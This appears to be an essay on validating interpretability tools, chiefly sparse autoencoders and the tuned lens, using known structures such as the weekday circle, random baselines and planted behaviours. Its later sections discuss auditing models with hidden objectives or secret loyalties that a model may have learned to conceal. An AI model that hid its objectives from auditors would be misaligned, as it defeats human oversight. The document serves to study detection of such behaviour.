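Two other assumptions are hard to meet. The ideal decoder can use negative weights, whereas SAEs normally can't. Positive combinations of two vectors cover only the wedge between them, so an ordinary SAE needs at least three entries for a circle centred on zero. The theorem also assumes that the right k entries exist, which SAE training doesn't guarantee.

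### Testing SAEs on 48 artificial shapes

To see what SAEs do in practice, the team built artificial activations from chosen shapes. They used eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, with six versions of each. They placed all 48 shapes in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space, rescaled them to the same typical size, and made each activation by adding points from four of them. They then trained SAEs with 512 entries, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

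To measure capture, they selected the few entries that best explained a shape, discarded the rest, and calculated how much of the shape's variation the SAE could still rebuild. The result depended on the number of active entries:

- With very few, unrelated shapes shared entries and each shape was shattered.
- With an intermediate number, compact groups formed.
- With many, redundant entries piled up on each shape, which is dilution.

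The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active entries, which is surprisingly few because four typical shapes from this collection together occupy about ten dimensions. With one active entry per shape, even the best SAEs can't have captured most of the shapes completely.

### Dilution in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text and dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 entries. They analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For shapes such as days, colours, ages and temperatures, they again kept only the best few entries and measured how much of the shape was rebuilt as they added more. On average, this share levelled off only when the number of entries was well above the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which puts current SAEs in the dilution regime.

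Individual SAE entries responded to parts of a shape. For calendar years, many entries were active once every ten years, following the last digit, while others followed the decade. For weekdays, entries responded more strongly to particular days, and the regions they covered differed between SAE designs.

Individual entries matched poorly across SAEs, but the SAEs agreed closely in how they responded to points on a single shape. An auditor comparing two SAEs should therefore compare groups of entries rather than look for the same "Monday" entry in both.

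### How a good score can hide a broken circle

Suppose an SAE has seven entries, one pointing at each day's corner of the heptagon. It can reconstruct every day with one active entry and zero error. An SAE that captured the plane would also have zero error, so reconstruction error can't be used to distinguish the two. Someone reading descriptions of the seven entries would see "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, with no sign that they form a cycle.

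An SAE can also lose the whole circle with little effect on its explained variance, because that score is an average over all tokens. If one token in 1,000 is a weekday, and weekdays vary about as much as other tokens, losing the circle would lower the explained variance by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Looking for the ring in the rebuilt activations doesn't solve the problem either, because any SAE that rebuilds the activations accurately preserves the ring, however it divides the ring among its entries. A useful control has to test whether the tool can pick out a small group of entries for the days of the week.

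### Grouping entries by when they are active

The search by Engels and colleagues grouped entries that point in similar directions. This works well for a shattered heptagon, where neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so the search can link all seven through their neighbours. It would fail if two entries at right angles captured the plane, because their similarity is zero. It could also fail if each entry had a second component of equal length in a direction of its own. The similarity between neighbours would then fall to 0.31, and a threshold of 0.5 would no longer link them.

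Bhalla and colleagues instead group entries by when they are active. They set sᵢ to +1 if entry i is active on a token and −1 if it isn't, then fit an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The numbers h account for how often each entry is active on its own. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two entries and is zero exactly when they are independent given all the others. Entries with positive couplings tend to be active together, as in capture, while those with negative couplings exclude one another, as in shattering. An algorithm then finds communities of entries with strong couplings of either sign.

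The researchers compared five measures of similarity on three entries each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three concepts best, while cosine similarity failed to separate them. The test covered only nine entries, chosen with the help of labels, so it gives reason to doubt cosine clustering but does not prove that it fails in general. Cosine clustering did find weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral.

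The Ising method, which used no labels, recovered temperature, colours and political bias from one Llama SAE, and also an unexpected shape for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues don't list weekdays among the recovered shapes. They call grouping features after training a workaround.

One obstacle could be that weekday entries are rarely active. If two independent entries are each active on one token in 10,000, they are active together on about one token in 100 million. A researcher would need several hundred million tokens to tell whether two such entries exclude each other or just rarely coincide.

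Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, give a related reason not to rely on direction alone. They measure how much two entries interact in practice as

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × E[zᵢzⱼ]

which multiplies the overlap in direction by the average product of the two weights. If the "Monday" and "Tuesday" entries are never active together, their interaction is zero, even with a cosine similarity of 0.62.

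### A blind spot for long numbers

Štefánik and colleagues found a weakness in the tuned lens, a widely used tool, by comparing it with their sine-wave probe on numbers that span several tokens. The tuned lens translates an activation from a middle layer into a prediction of the model's output. For each layer, it learns a linear map that approximates the effect of all the later layers.

Llama splits 123,456,789 into the tokens 123, 456 and 789. The researchers wanted to know whether the activation at 789 still contains the two earlier tokens. They took news articles published after the models' training data ended, replaced the numbers with longer ones of two to six tokens, and tried to read the earlier tokens from the last token's activation.

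In Llama 3.2 1B, the sine-wave probe identified the second-to-last token of a number 99% of the time. Its accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. The tuned lens recovered number tokens from at most two tokens back, and then only about half the time. An auditor with only the lens would have concluded that the model loses most of a long number almost immediately.

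The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which was trained for exactly this task. The lens was trained to predict the model's later output, and a model that has just read 789 is unlikely to output 456. But the lens did sometimes recover ordinary words from five tokens back, so it seems to have particular difficulty with numbers.

The test also shows why a control needs a second method. The auditor knows that 456 is in the text, but not that it is still in the activation. Without the probe's success, the auditor could not have known that the lens had missed anything.

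Calendar words had also shown that the probe had trouble with the first item in a list. An overall score of six days out of seven might have hidden this problem.

### Would a partly random tool pass?

A control can't show that a tool works if a useless tool can also pass it. Korznikov and colleagues checked several standard tests of SAEs for this problem by preventing parts of the SAEs from learning. One baseline kept the dictionary entries at their random starting directions. Another fixed the encoder, which determines when each entry is active. A third let the entries move, but kept their cosine similarity with their starting directions at 0.8 or higher.

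| Test | Fully trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of entries | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding concepts with a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baselines came very close, though the third is less random than it sounds, because an entry that starts at right angles to a real feature can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Even so, a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

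Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A larger language model wrote a description of each sampled SAE entry, then used the description to judge which highlighted tokens had activated it. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar. Scores fell to near chance only when they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

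The entries in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those in trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

This matters for a weekday control because each day is a single token, so an SAE on a random network could easily have a "Monday" entry and a "Tuesday" entry. Finding entries for all seven days would not show that the SAE had detected anything the model learned. Finding the days in calendar order would be better evidence, since random vectors would rarely produce that order. The comparison network also needs random embeddings, because trained embeddings could already contain a circle.

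Other tests give mixed results. In *SAEBench* (2025), SAEs scored higher on trained models than on random ones by most measures that use labels. But on one test of whether an SAE can selectively disrupt a probe, they scored higher on the random version of Pythia-1B.

Another kind of negative control is statistical. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compares each SAE entry with an artificial copy, called a knockoff. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real entries but carry no extra information about the labels. The method rejects any entry that is no more useful than its knockoff for predicting the labels. In a test on sentiment in film reviews, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries, the method kept 129 of the 512 most active entries in an SAE for Pythia-70M.

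This guarantee depends on a good model of how the entries behave. Enkhbayar assumed bell-shaped distributions, but SAE entries are zero most of the time. Rejection also doesn't prove that the other 383 entries are noise, since the test may have missed weaker signals.

### Pointing the right way without being active

An SAE entry may be useless for monitoring even if it points in almost exactly the right direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this on a small artificial model with 32 features in 8 dimensions. The model represented 22 of the features well, and a good SAE had an entry closely aligned with each of them. But two of those entries were never active when their features were present, despite cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998.

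This happened because the small model had placed some features in opposite directions along the same line, and the SAE used one entry for both. Researchers usually ignore the sign of the cosine similarity, so the entry matched both features, but it could be active for only one of them because SAE weights can't be negative.

This error is easy to make with circles. On a heptagon centred on zero, Thursday and Friday both have a cosine similarity of −0.90 with Monday. If the auditor ignored the sign, an entry that points exactly at Monday would just pass the usual threshold of 0.90 for all three days, even though it would never be active for Thursday or Friday. On a month circle, January and July point in exactly opposite directions.

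The two inactive matches could still steer the model. Steering the model in the negative direction along the entry strongly increased the missing feature, although removing the entry had no effect. An auditor therefore has to test a tool separately for monitoring and for steering.

Bal incorrectly states in the abstract that up to 77% of features above the 0.90 bar were inactive in a poor SAE. The 77% is 17 of all 22 matches, and only one of those 17 was above the bar. In a more carefully controlled rerun, 3 of the 18 features above the bar were inactive. The study has one author and relies mostly on toy models. In a trial on GPT-2 small, only seven of 83 concepts passed a lower bar of 0.5, and one of the seven was inactive.

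### From weekdays to hidden objectives

Weekdays are an easy target for an auditing tool because their names are common single tokens with known labels. A hidden objective is harder to find because the auditor doesn't know what to look for, and it may affect a model's behaviour only in rare situations that no particular word marks. The model may also have learned to conceal the objective, which there is no reason to expect with weekdays.

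The artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues gives an idea of how much a feature's frequency affects whether an SAE recovers it. The most common feature they planted was active in one of every 16 samples, and the rarest in one of about 316,000. If the SAEs had recovered only the most common features, a recovery rate of 8% would cover those active in at least one of every 35 samples. The best design recovered 43%, which would cover those active in at least one of about every 1,100. The exact limits won't carry over to real models.

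In *AuditBench*, the benefit of tools that read or change activations depended on how a model had learned its hidden behaviour. Training a model to have a secret loyalty is unlikely to disturb its weekday circle much, whichever method is used, so testing the tools on that circle probably couldn't have predicted where they would help.

The most effective tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested used other language models to write varied prompts for the target. These tools work from the target's answers, so a circle in the activations can't test them.

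### Planted behaviours and known circuits

A model with a planted behaviour is much closer to what an auditor is looking for than a known circle is. But planting a behaviour can fail, so the model needs checking before it serves as a control. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes such a check on 13 *AuditBench* models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B, with the lower confidence limit on the difference above 20 percentage points.

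Only seven of the 13 passed. If a tool had found nothing in the other six, the auditor couldn't have known whether the tool had failed. The six may still show their behaviour on other prompts, but they are poor controls until someone shows that they do.

Small networks with known circuits allow a more exact test. A network trained on addition mod 113 might use five of 56 possible frequencies, and a different random seed gives a different set. There are 3.8 million ways to choose five, so a tool that finds the right ones is very unlikely to have done so by chance, and its designer can't have tuned it to the answer in advance. A designer could tune a tool to find weekdays, because their order is the same in every model. Clock and pizza networks are a harder test because their embeddings are similar, so a tool has to examine more than the embeddings to tell the algorithms apart.

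Llama-3.1-8B allows a similar test at a realistic size. A tool that claims to find circuits should pick out many of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues traced, although they chose the cut-off by eye, so the list is approximate.

| Control | What a pass can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday circle | the tool detects a common, labelled structure in this model | that it detects rare or unnamed ones |
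| Artificial activations | the share of known features it recovers | that real activations have the same make-up |
| Small network with a known circuit | it identifies the right mechanism | that it works on a large language model |
| Planted behaviour | it finds that behaviour, instilled in that way | that it finds behaviours that arose in other ways |
| Random network | its score depends on what the model learned | that it describes what the model learned correctly |

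### The case for a cheap check

The best reply to these objections is that a control can be useful without resembling a hidden objective, because many failures are simple mistakes. An auditor may read the wrong layer, use an SAE made for another version of the model, or reverse a sign.

In Bal's study, a simple model with a known answer exposed a mistake in the steering test. The first version of the test always pushed in the positive direction, even when an entry matched its feature with the opposite sign. The simple model revealed this because the measured effect was exactly zero where it should have been positive. Without that check, the error would have looked like a finding about SAEs.

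A failure on this check is more informative than a pass. Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a tool could find a hidden objective in a new model. A tool that could do so would find the weekday circle 95% of the time, and one that couldn't would still find it 80% of the time. If the tool finds the circle, the auditor's estimate rises only to 34%. If the tool misses it, the estimate falls to 10%. The check takes a few minutes, so it is worth running before a long audit and stopping if the tool fails.

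Auditors could learn more from a tool's passes by making the control progressively harder. Laboratories find a test's limit this way, diluting a sample until the test no longer detects it. An auditor could start with weekdays, move on to months, and then try rarer names that take several tokens, such as constellations in a model with a star sphere. The auditor could extend the series with planted behaviours of varying rarity. Where the tool stopped working would be a rough guide to how far to trust it when it finds nothing.
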